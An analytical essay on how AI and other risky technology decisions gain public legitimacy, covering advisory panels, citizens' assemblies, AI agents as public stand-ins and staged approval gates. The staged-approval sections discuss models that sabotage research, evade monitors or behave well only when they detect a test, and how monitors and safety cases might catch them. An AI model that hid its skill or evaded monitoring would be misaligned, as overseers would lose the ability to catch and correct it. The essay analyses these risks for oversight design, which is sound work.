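Louise Bedsworth, who chaired Harvard's SCoPEx Advisory Committee for a time, thinks it started too late. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Bedsworth recalls that the project had been under way for several years, at least as an idea, when the committee began. The committee couldn't influence the early choices, and some outsiders accused Harvard of creating it just to justify the experiment.

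Earlier consultation might not have saved the flight, because the Saami Council saw no acceptable reason to carry out the project in Sweden or anywhere else, as its *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* shows. *Dimming the midnight sun?* argues that the researchers' silence pushed the Council into an alliance with the campaigners. It contrasts this with a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef, where Australian researchers had the consent of the local Indigenous organisation and one of its observers took part. The comparison is suggestive, but the technology and the people were different. An early refusal would still have helped Harvard, because it would have come before the researchers chose a site and launch date.

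Consent from a representative body doesn't always mean that the people it represents agree, either. One of the two Haida councils on the islands concerned approved an ocean experiment off British Columbia, but many Haida people rejected the experiment and said the council didn't speak for them.

### Nine days at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed the members, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement gave them no power to stop a product and did not commit Google to responding to their advice.

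Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reports that nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on gay and transgender rights, immigration and the environment. Google dissolved the whole council on 4 April, before it had changed any decision.

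Google could have argued that conservatives are a large part of the public and belong on such a council. The employees could have answered that a company shouldn't give influence over facial recognition to someone who opposes the rights of people it might be used against. Both arguments have some merit, but Google had published no rule for choosing members, so it could defend James's appointment only as its own choice. Selection by lot, as in a citizens' assembly, avoids that problem because nobody picks the individual members.

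### The AI companies' own bodies

The leading AI companies now rely mostly on permanent bodies with legal powers. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can elect a majority of the company's directors, and they also have the approval and review powers mentioned earlier. Their appointments include the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. But under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is best known for its decisions about who sits on the board, and there is no public record of it blocking a model.

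OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of its board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 preserved that power. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used it, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has stopped several dangerous releases or approved everything. The committee also depends on the company's staff for information, which is a greater weakness now that the Preparedness team is gone.

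Newer councils have less authority. In 2025 OpenAI appointed eight specialists to advise it on users' well-being, but said it remained responsible for its decisions. Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security the same year.

The public did not choose the people on these bodies. A trustee may be wise, independent and deeply concerned about humanity, but nobody outside the company can vote the trustee out. These bodies are therefore better suited to catching mistakes than to giving permission on the public's behalf.

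Experts on AI safety also seem more comfortable with the first job. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and nonprofits about 50 possible safety practices. Of these specialists, 98% agreed that companies should let third parties audit their models. On a scale from −2 to 2, support averaged 1.8 for audits but only 0.9 for notifying the people a decision affects, which was among the five lowest scores. On notification, 22% answered "I don't know". Opinions may have changed since the survey.

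### Open invitations to comment

A team could avoid choosing representatives by inviting everyone to comment. Governments have tried this with AI, and *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three attempts. In one, the United States government asked whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models.

| Country | Open for comment | Submissions | What the government did with them |
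|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Published a reply that linked concerns to planned measures |
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Mentioned the comments in its report without showing their influence |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure and content |

Few ordinary people took part. In Colombia, academics sent 42 of the 73 responses. The ministry had released its draft plan only two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. In the United States, individuals sent about three quarters of the comments, but the government had asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. The anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models, though this may reflect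 who heard of the consultation more than what Americans think.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response. This seems a little harsh on Australia, which also held a town hall for 345 people and a series of smaller meetings, and created a temporary expert group on AI safeguards after submissions called for specialised oversight. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that it had used relevant contributions to refine its plan. Aaronson and Moreno can't rule out that comments influenced officials who didn't record it. But people who wrote to the US government couldn't find out whether anyone had taken their arguments seriously.

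An AI company would probably do better to publish a short draft decision early than to open a comment page the week before a release. It should then list the main objections it received, with its answer to each and any resulting changes.

### Captured or decorative

Critics of panels could cite all these cases. An organisation that wants to go ahead picks the members, controls what they see, and can usually ignore or dissolve the panel. A weak panel may even do harm, because the team can point to it when the public asks who checked the decision.

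The bird flu case suggests that capture is rarely complete. The biosecurity board's first recommendation went against the researchers' interests and embarrassed the agency that ran the board, and the government still accepted it. Even after the reversal, the board's report published the minority's reasons. Fouchier had also told the board about a further mutation, which by Osterholm's account made the virus both transmissible and deadly. The board advised keeping this kind of information out of the paper. It may have kept the worst detail out of print, though it lost most of the argument about publication.

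A company can make capture harder by letting the panel call its own meetings, choose its own speakers and spend a budget the company can't cut during a review. Members could serve a single long term, so that they can't earn reappointment by pleasing the executives. None of this helps if the panel is only there for show. The best test is whether its advice has ever changed a decision, and outsiders can check that only if the company publishes the advice and what it did next.

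### How many people to answer to

Saunders wants a team to seek as broad an authority as it can. Some people who otherwise like this principle worry that broad groups hold a team only to the values all their members share. A few people who follow the work closely can judge a complicated trade-off, but a million people who hear about it in passing can only apply very simple rules. Some of them will misunderstand the team's public statements, so the team will say less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until all its statements come from the press office.

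SCoPEx offers some support for this. After the Saami objection, one of the lead investigators said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Approval also becomes harder to get as more groups have to agree. If each group has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a plan that needs the approval of five groups fails 41% of the time, and one that needs the approval of twenty fails 88% of the time. The plans that survive will tend to be the blandest.

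But that calculation is about vetoes, and a team can answer to many people without giving each of them one. The critics suggest letting a small, trusted group examine the team closely, in a way the wider public can observe, much as auditors examine a company's accounts. They accept that the group can be too small, or too similar to the team, to notice when the team breaks its promises. Another suggestion is to ask how many people without a conflict of interest have thought carefully about the decision, and how far they agree. Ten advisers picked by the team would score badly on that measure, as would a million people who had read only a headline about the decision.

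For most deployments, a small panel with full access and a duty to publish its reasons is probably enough. It is less adequate when a step would put everyone at serious risk, because trust between the team and the panel doesn't give either the right to accept that risk for other people. A team that invites only people it already trusts is also likely to leave out groups in the position of the Saami Council, which deserved to hear about the balloon flight from the people planning it, whether or not it had any expertise in balloons.

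## Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot, which can bring in people an AI team would never think to invite. The members study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The OECD counted 716 exercises of this general kind in its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. Germany alone launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026). Most such exercises concern matters such as town planning, health services or climate policy. Only a few have dealt with AI, and no leading AI company is known to have asked one whether to take an irreversible step.

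### From lottery to report

Organisers usually draw lots twice. They first invite a random sample, from about 2,000 people in a small town to 30,000 for a national process. They then draw again from those who volunteer, so that the final group matches the population in age, gender, region, and income or education. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed the OECD's cases up to 2019 and found that organisers paid members in 44% of them. Payment seems to bring in more young people and people on low incomes.

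The members first learn about the subject. An independent team chooses the reading material and a varied set of experts, interest groups and affected people, who make their case and answer questions. Members can often ask for more witnesses. They then discuss the options in small groups, with trained facilitators who try to get everyone to speak, and draft recommendations together. The whole assembly votes on the final text. The report often includes a minority view, and the authority that commissioned the assembly is supposed to reply in public.

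Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives average sizes and lengths for the main formats:

| Format | People per panel | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | One event | Opinions before and after |

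Nearly all organisers also needed at least five weeks to prepare before the first meeting, and about half needed twelve or more. So even a jury takes about ten weeks in total, and a full assembly takes a year.

Nearly all these bodies only advise. In the 55 cases where the OECD could find out what happened to the recommendations, authorities carried out more than half of them in 76% of cases and none in 11%. These figures may overstate how often authorities act on recommendations, because authorities that ignored their citizens may also be the ones that kept no record of it.

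Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 shows how advice can lead to a binding decision. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament debated the recommendation, and the government held a referendum in which about two thirds of voters approved the change. The public consented directly through the referendum, so the assembly didn't have to consent on its behalf.

### What a hundred people can show

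Suppose the public is evenly split on whether a company should publish a model's weights. In 95 out of 100 random groups of n people, the share of supporters will be within this distance of 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For 100 people the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so an assembly could easily start with 42 supporters or 58. For 1,000 people the margin is about 3 points. A company that only wants to know how many people support publication should run an ordinary survey, which is cheaper and more accurate.

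A hundred people provide variety. A minority that makes up 5% of the population has less than a 1% chance of being absent from a random group of 100. That chance rises to 17% for a jury of 34 and 54% for a panel of 12.

These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. Most people don't, and those who do are presumably more interested in the subject. Matching volunteers to the census can't fully correct for this. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK also matched its members to the public by how worried they were about climate change, and an assembly on AI could do something similar. But organisers who adjust the mix of opinions may look as if they are arranging the result.

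The formula also describes only the members' views on arrival. By the final vote, they have heard the same witnesses and persuaded each other, so a vote of 80 to 20 does not reflect 100 independent judgments, and a misleading briefing would have misled them all.

### Polls and opinion maps

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in 1988, as Chwalisz notes. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced material, let them discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey shows what participants think once they know more, but they don't write anything together. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, calls such polls valuable but just "an interactive survey". That description is fair, though a survey may be enough for a company that has already worked out three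 release plans and wants to know which one informed people prefer. If the company wants participants to propose another plan, it needs an assembly.

Online opinion mapping requires less of participants than an assembly does. On the platform Pol.is, people write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that every group supports. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), digital participation in Taiwan has gathered opinions on hundreds of disputed issues, including the regulation of Uber. But people don't have to learn anything before they vote, and participants select themselves unless the organisers recruit them at random. The method is most useful for finding out what worries people before anyone drafts the question for an assembly.

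### The Cambridge board

The closest precedent for putting a risky technical decision to lay people comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. The laboratory would work at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, thought this too dangerous in a crowded city. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend work at the two highest levels for three months. Both complied, and the council later extended the pause.

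The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The chairman was a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. The others were a physician, a structural engineer, a philosopher of science, a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a former city councillor and a community activist. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They met for more than 100 hours over about four months, visited laboratories, and heard from scientists on both sides. The hearings included a mock trial in which the two sides questioned each other and the board acted as jury.

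In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the national safety guidelines, with extra conditions. The universities would have to train their staff, use specially weakened bacteria for P3 work, check whether organisms were escaping, and give the community a place on their safety committees. A city committee would oversee the research. The board also held that scientists may not expose the public to risks for the sake of knowledge unless informed citizens are willing to accept them. In February the council put the recommendations into an ordinance, the first of its kind in the United States, and banned work at the highest containment level.

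The board delayed the universities' riskier experiments by about seven months. In hindsight, many of the precautions were probably unnecessary, since the feared accidents never happened. The board also gave researchers clear rules. The biotechnology company Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1982, and the city later became a centre of the industry.

The board was not a citizens' assembly, because an official picked its members and could have picked others. Eight people are also too few to represent a city. But unlike most assemblies, the board began after the research had stopped and answered to a council that could make its conclusions law, so Harvard couldn't simply ignore them.

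### What AI companies have tried

AI companies' experiments with public input have had much less at stake. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Pol.is. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A small research model that Anthropic trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and performed about as well. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models.

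In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI said beforehand that the experiments would not bind it, and none is known to have affected a release. The company then set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people and made some changes to its written rules for how its models behave.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran the largest exercises, which were deliberative polls organised with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University. Meta called them community forums. The first, in 2022, brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The next, in 2023, asked about 1,500 people in four countries how AI chatbots should behave. Meta treated the results as advice, and no product decision is publicly known to have depended on them.

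All three companies asked how a product should behave, but not whether to build it, release it or publish its weights. The public's permission matters most for those three decisions.

### The assemblies of 2025 and 2026

EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a citizens' assembly that a research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held in November 2025 with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. The report also draws on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the report, the assembly's members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide on their own. The organisers wanted to inform public debate rather than a particular decision, but a company planning to let AI systems approve their own successors would still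 have reason to read the report.

Britain may be the next to hold a citizens' assembly on AI. A June 2026 report urges the Scottish and UK governments to involve the public in this way (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*, 2026).

The Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, was an advocacy event rather than a citizens' assembly. The Future of Life Institute organised the one-day event to press Congress to act faster on AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The institute invited the speakers, who included politicians, actors, religious leaders and bereaved parents. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while former White House strategist Steve Bannon wanted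 to cut China off from American chips. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, saw this difference as showing the limits of their alliance.

A citizens' assembly would have had people with those two views question witnesses together and try to write a recommendation both sides could accept. The Washington event had no such task and produced no decision, though Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The event usefully showed that worry about AI crosses party lines, but people who choose to attend a campaign event can't tell a company what the public would accept.

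### AI agents as stand-ins

Assemblies are slow, and a company can't show a hundred strangers its most sensitive test results. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a possible way around both problems. Each person talks to an AI agent about their views, and the agent then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI system drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion. All eight researchers list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

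The researchers began with 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, held among agents representing invented people. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time, which is not how people usually behave. To make agreement harder, the researchers then had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

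The researchers randomly varied how the agents argued in 5,947 budget discussions. Agents had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Arguing more logically made no significant difference. A participant who knew this could gain influence without a better case.

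The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three methods: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, using agents closed 68% of the gap between the worst method and the best. On perceived fairness, it closed 82%, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

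These results are encouraging for such a new method, but the comparison is narrower than the term "in person" suggests. Participants in that group talked to four AI agents playing invented people, and nobody deliberated with another human. When asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split. Four in five were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

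Being satisfied with a decision is also different from having permitted it. Discussions among invented people can help a team rehearse a consultation and find flaws in its rules, but they can't make a decision legitimate, because no real person has agreed to it. An agent that speaks for a real person has a better claim to legitimacy, much like a lawyer who negotiates for a client, but a client normally hears the terms before signing. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss private information that companies can't readily share. People then couldn't check what their agents had accepted for them. If the company also supplied the agents, it could influence both sides of the negotiation.

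Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots, so a thousand of them could add little independent judgment. An outside body could reduce these problems by running the agents on several companies' models and letting the people the agents represent approve or reject the final text. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. The Swiss assembly's members would probably insist on that, since they didn't want AI deciding in their place.

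### What to ask citizens

According to a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American organisation that studies democracy, public deliberation is unsuitable for questions that are purely technical, need only a yes or no, or require an immediate answer. "Should we release this model on Thursday?" needs only a yes or no, and needs it quickly. "Can this model help a novice make a dangerous virus?" is a technical question for people who know about viruses.

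Citizens are much better placed to say how much risk they would accept and in return for what, which expert forecasts don't settle. They can also judge who should benefit, who should pay for any damage, and who should be able to stop the project. If a team asks them early enough, they can set conditions that the team can apply later without reconvening them. For example, they could require that nobody publish a model's weights until outside testers have confirmed certain limits on what the model can do.

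An assembly could also consider well beforehand whether any private company should ever carry out a pivotal act, though it can't vet a secret operation with two days' notice.

A hundred people chosen at random have no mandate from everyone else, so their approval alone shouldn't authorise an irreversible step. But a company could promise that if an assembly rejects a step, the company will wait until an elected government has considered the matter. The assembly could then delay the step but not block it permanently, and the final decision would rest with people whom voters can remove.

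### Can ordinary people judge this?

The Cambridge board is some evidence against the usual objection that AI is too complicated for people with no training. Eight people who knew little about recombinant DNA at the start produced conditions that scientists could work with, some stricter than the national rules. They needed to understand enough to notice when an expert was avoiding a question, but not enough to do the experiments, and 100 hours was apparently sufficient for that.

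But it was only one board, and the biology changed slowly enough for its members to keep up, whereas AI may change too fast. Claude's large improvement at speeding up AI training code took eleven months, about as long as an average assembly takes from start to finish. Members who learned about AI at the first meeting would have been voting on out-of-date information at the last. A shorter jury suits AI better, and organisers could recall the same members for a day or two when the evidence changes.

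### Who writes the question?

Even if a lottery selects the members fairly, a sponsor can influence the result through the wording of the question. "How should we share the benefits of this release?" assumes that there will be a release, and "On what conditions should we release it?" also steers people toward one. "On what conditions, if any, would you accept this release?" at least lets people refuse. The sponsor can also choose experts who favor its position, or leave out a worrying test result that nobody else knows about.

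DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* recommends disclosing who paid and publishing the authority's response. These rules help, but a company that sponsors an assembly on its own model has an unusual advantage because it owns most of the evidence. It should hand over the money at the start and let an independent organiser run everything, and critics of the company should help write the question and the briefing. Assembly members should also be able to call their own witnesses, a right they had in only 35% of the OECD's cases. Reviewers who have seen the confidential results could tell members whether the company's summary is honest.

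### One country's lottery, everyone's risk

An American assembly can't accept a risk on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who have an equal claim to be consulted under the all-affected principle. Before the COP26 climate conference in 2021, organisers tried a worldwide lottery. They picked 100 points on the globe, weighted by population, and worked with community organisations near each point to find members (Global Assembly, *The Core Assembly*). The group represented the world's population fairly well, but the distribution of seats among countries was politically odd. With 100 seats for about eight billion people, the United States can expect four, and a country of ten million has about a 12% chance of getting one or more.

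Holding separate panels in many countries makes it easier for each public to recognise one as its own. The World Wide Views project has done this four times for global environmental issues, with a total of 150 one-day panels averaging 120 people each. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists similar options for AI, including regional panels that feed into international summits. A company could begin with five or six juries on different continents, all using the same question and evidence. The juries might well disagree. If the jury in Chicago accepted a risk that the juries in Lagos and Jakarta rejected, the company would learn that it does not have the world's permission and whose objections it still has to answer.

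## Staged approvals

A jury that meets before a model exists can only set conditions, so someone has to check later whether the finished model meets them. Staged approval organises those checks by splitting one irreversible step into smaller ones. Before each step, the team shows evidence to people outside the team, who can refuse to let it continue. Drug companies test new drugs this way, first on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. A mistake in the smallest trial harms few people, and the results help regulators decide whether to allow a larger trial.

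### Asilomar

The best-known precedent comes from the recombinant DNA research that later worried Cambridge. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the moratorium.

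In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to grade experiments by estimated risk and match each grade with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories and specially weakened bacteria. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 NIH turned the scheme into rules for the research it funded. The feared accidents didn't happen, so NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Spreading altered bacteria outdoors, which is much harder to reverse than a laboratory experiment, came last. A company first did it with government approval in 1987, on a strawberry field in California.

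Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a scientist, and the rest were lawyers, officials and journalists. The meeting did not include people who lived near the laboratories, environmental groups, or the technicians and cleaners who would have caught any infection first. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that the scientists had made public policy in private. Cambridge residents had a say only because their city insisted on it.

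NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for much of the research. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. AI companies run on private money and are racing for much larger profits. Unlike a bacterium, an advanced AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

### From training to published weights

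A company that means to publish a powerful model's weights could face five gates, or checkpoints, along the way.

Before training, nobody can test the model, so outsiders have to judge the plan. They need to know how capable the company expects the model to be, how the company will protect the weights from theft, which tests it will run during training, and which results would make it stop. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests introducing this review in stages. Companies would first notify the government of any training run above a set amount of computing. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval, as people already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield expects this to add little work for companies, since they already plan such runs carefully.

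The EU's AI Act already requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The United States had a similar rule, with a threshold ten times as high, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The gate before internal use matters because companies usually use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about decisions to use models internally than about public releases, and that companies may largely lack formal rules for these decisions. At this gate, the company should show that the model doesn't sabotage work or evade monitoring, and that the monitoring works.

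One rule for this gate would be fairly easy to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum essay (annawang, 2026), proposes that a company file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The hash would stop the company from testing one version and using another. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to fight a harmful model already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or cancel the exception.

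### When AI leads the research

The approval gate before AI leads the next model's development is the hardest to place, because developers already use AI for much of the work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

A company can set the threshold by what its AI achieves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts the highest level of danger at the point where AI becomes a superhuman research scientist. A company also reaches that level if AI helps it produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and it sustains that speed for several months. For comparison, the nonprofit METR found in November 2026 that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times'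 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But confirming a sustained speed-up takes months, and after four months at five times the normal pace, the company has already made 20 months of progress.

A waiting period does not require the measurement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal, under which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve the next ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

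The agency's power is the important part of this proposal, because with only a waiting period, the company could go ahead afterward whatever it had found. To get approval, the company would have to show that its AI systems don't tamper with their successors and that people can still understand and reject the changes those systems make. Auditors could check the second claim by planting faults in the training code and data and counting how many the company's staff and monitors find.

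### Mythos and the last two gates

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of a limited release. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by March 2026 the company had found that the model could hack about as well as a nation state. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing. Instead of selling access to everyone, it gave the model to Microsoft, Apple, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Fable 5 followed in June, which gave the defenders roughly two months' head start.

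Anthropic released the model in stages, but the stages did not require outside approval. The organisations could report what they found, but Anthropic alone decided who got the model and when to move to the next stage. The US government suspended Fable 5 in June, after the model had already been released.

Outside reviewers could have had a say at both points. Before a limited release, they would want to know how well the safeguards resist determined attempts to get around them, who will have access, and how quickly the company can revoke it. Before a wider release, they could ask what happened during the limited one, such as how many of the flaws the partners had repaired and whether anyone had tried to misuse the model.

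The gate before publishing weights needs different evidence, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards. Testers should remove them first, then train the model to be as harmful as they can. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to excel at biology and hacking, concluded that it stayed below the company's danger threshold, and asked outside experts to criticise the method. Running the model as a hosted service for several months would also reveal some problems, but not what people will do with a modified copy, so this gate should be the strictest of the five.

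### Safety cases

At each gate, the company should present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators have long asked for similar documents. In a safety case for internal use, the company might claim that over the next three months the model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage that nobody notices.

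Two smaller claims could support this: the model isn't skilled enough to sabotage research secretly, and monitors would catch it if it tried. Each needs its own evidence. For the first, testers might train a copy of the model to sabotage research as well as it can and show that it still fails. For the second, they might plant acts of sabotage and report how many the monitors missed. A reviewer then challenges the weakest point of the argument, perhaps by asking whether the model could have hidden its skill, or whether the monitors run on the same model they are watching. The reviewer can't do this if the company says only "our tests found no major concerns."

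A safety case also has to affect a decision. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming could not tell whether theirs had.

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed them for mature technology whose failures they understood well, and no argument can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice calls for, and rarely explain how they add up separate risks. A model that just meets a 1% limit in each of four areas could carry a total risk of nearly 4%.

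Westover (2026) makes the strongest criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, an honest reviewer would have to stop every such model. Westover instead expects commercial pressure to lead reviewers to accept weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

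That prediction may well be right, and it is a reason to protect the reviewers from pressure. Their question is still worth asking, because if a company can't explain why its model is safe, the reviewers have learned something important and should refuse approval.

### What three gates let through

Suppose a model has to pass three gates, each of which catches 60% of dangerous models. If the gates make their mistakes independently, a dangerous model has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, chance of passing all three. Safe models have to pass the same gates, and if each gate wrongly stops 10% of them, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, get through.

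Three gates that rely on the same tests will miss the same models, and then they work no better than one. Letting companies try again can also ruin the system:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models let through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 40% | 10% |
| Three independent gates | 6.4% | 27% |
| Three gates that all make the same mistakes | 40% | 10% |
| Three independent gates, with up to three tries at each | 48% | 0.3% |

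The last row assumes that the company resubmits the model unchanged and that each result depends partly on luck. Companies need some way to appeal, or the gates will block too many good models. But reviewers should require a real change before another attempt, and they should see every earlier failure.

Real gates will probably miss some of the same models. Suppose 30% of dangerous models have a flaw that no current test can find, such as behaving well whenever the model detects a test, and each gate catches six in seven of the rest. Each gate still catches 60% of dangerous models, but the three together let about 30% through, and a fourth gate of the same kind would hardly help. A new method that exposed half of the hidden flaws, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings, would reduce that to about 15%.

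The number of companies matters too, for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse. If five companies each bring a dangerous model to three independent gates, the chance that at least one model gets through is 28%.

False alarms create a political problem. If one in twenty proposed models is dangerous, the three independent gates will stop about 47 dangerous models and 257 safe ones in every thousand proposals. Companies could truthfully say that most of the models they had to hold back were harmless, and they would surely use this to demand weaker gates.

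### Who could refuse

Amodei's own proposals have moved towards earlier checks. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared powerful AI models to aircraft. Under its proposal, independent testers would examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei thought Mythos had proved that AI was powerful enough to need binding rules. He also thought laws requiring only disclosure were out of date.

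In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) concluded that safety work could not keep up unless companies slowed down. Amodei's November plan would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would let the government block those steps as well as releases. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland expects bitter disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather have the government decide than let companies judge their own products.

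Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small part of this plan. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that it also postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks, to January, and meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Those fixes are a good argument for pausing to check, but the 14-day limit is harder to defend. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, according to the model used in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Short tests may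 also miss faults that appear only when a model works for weeks or alongside many copies of itself.

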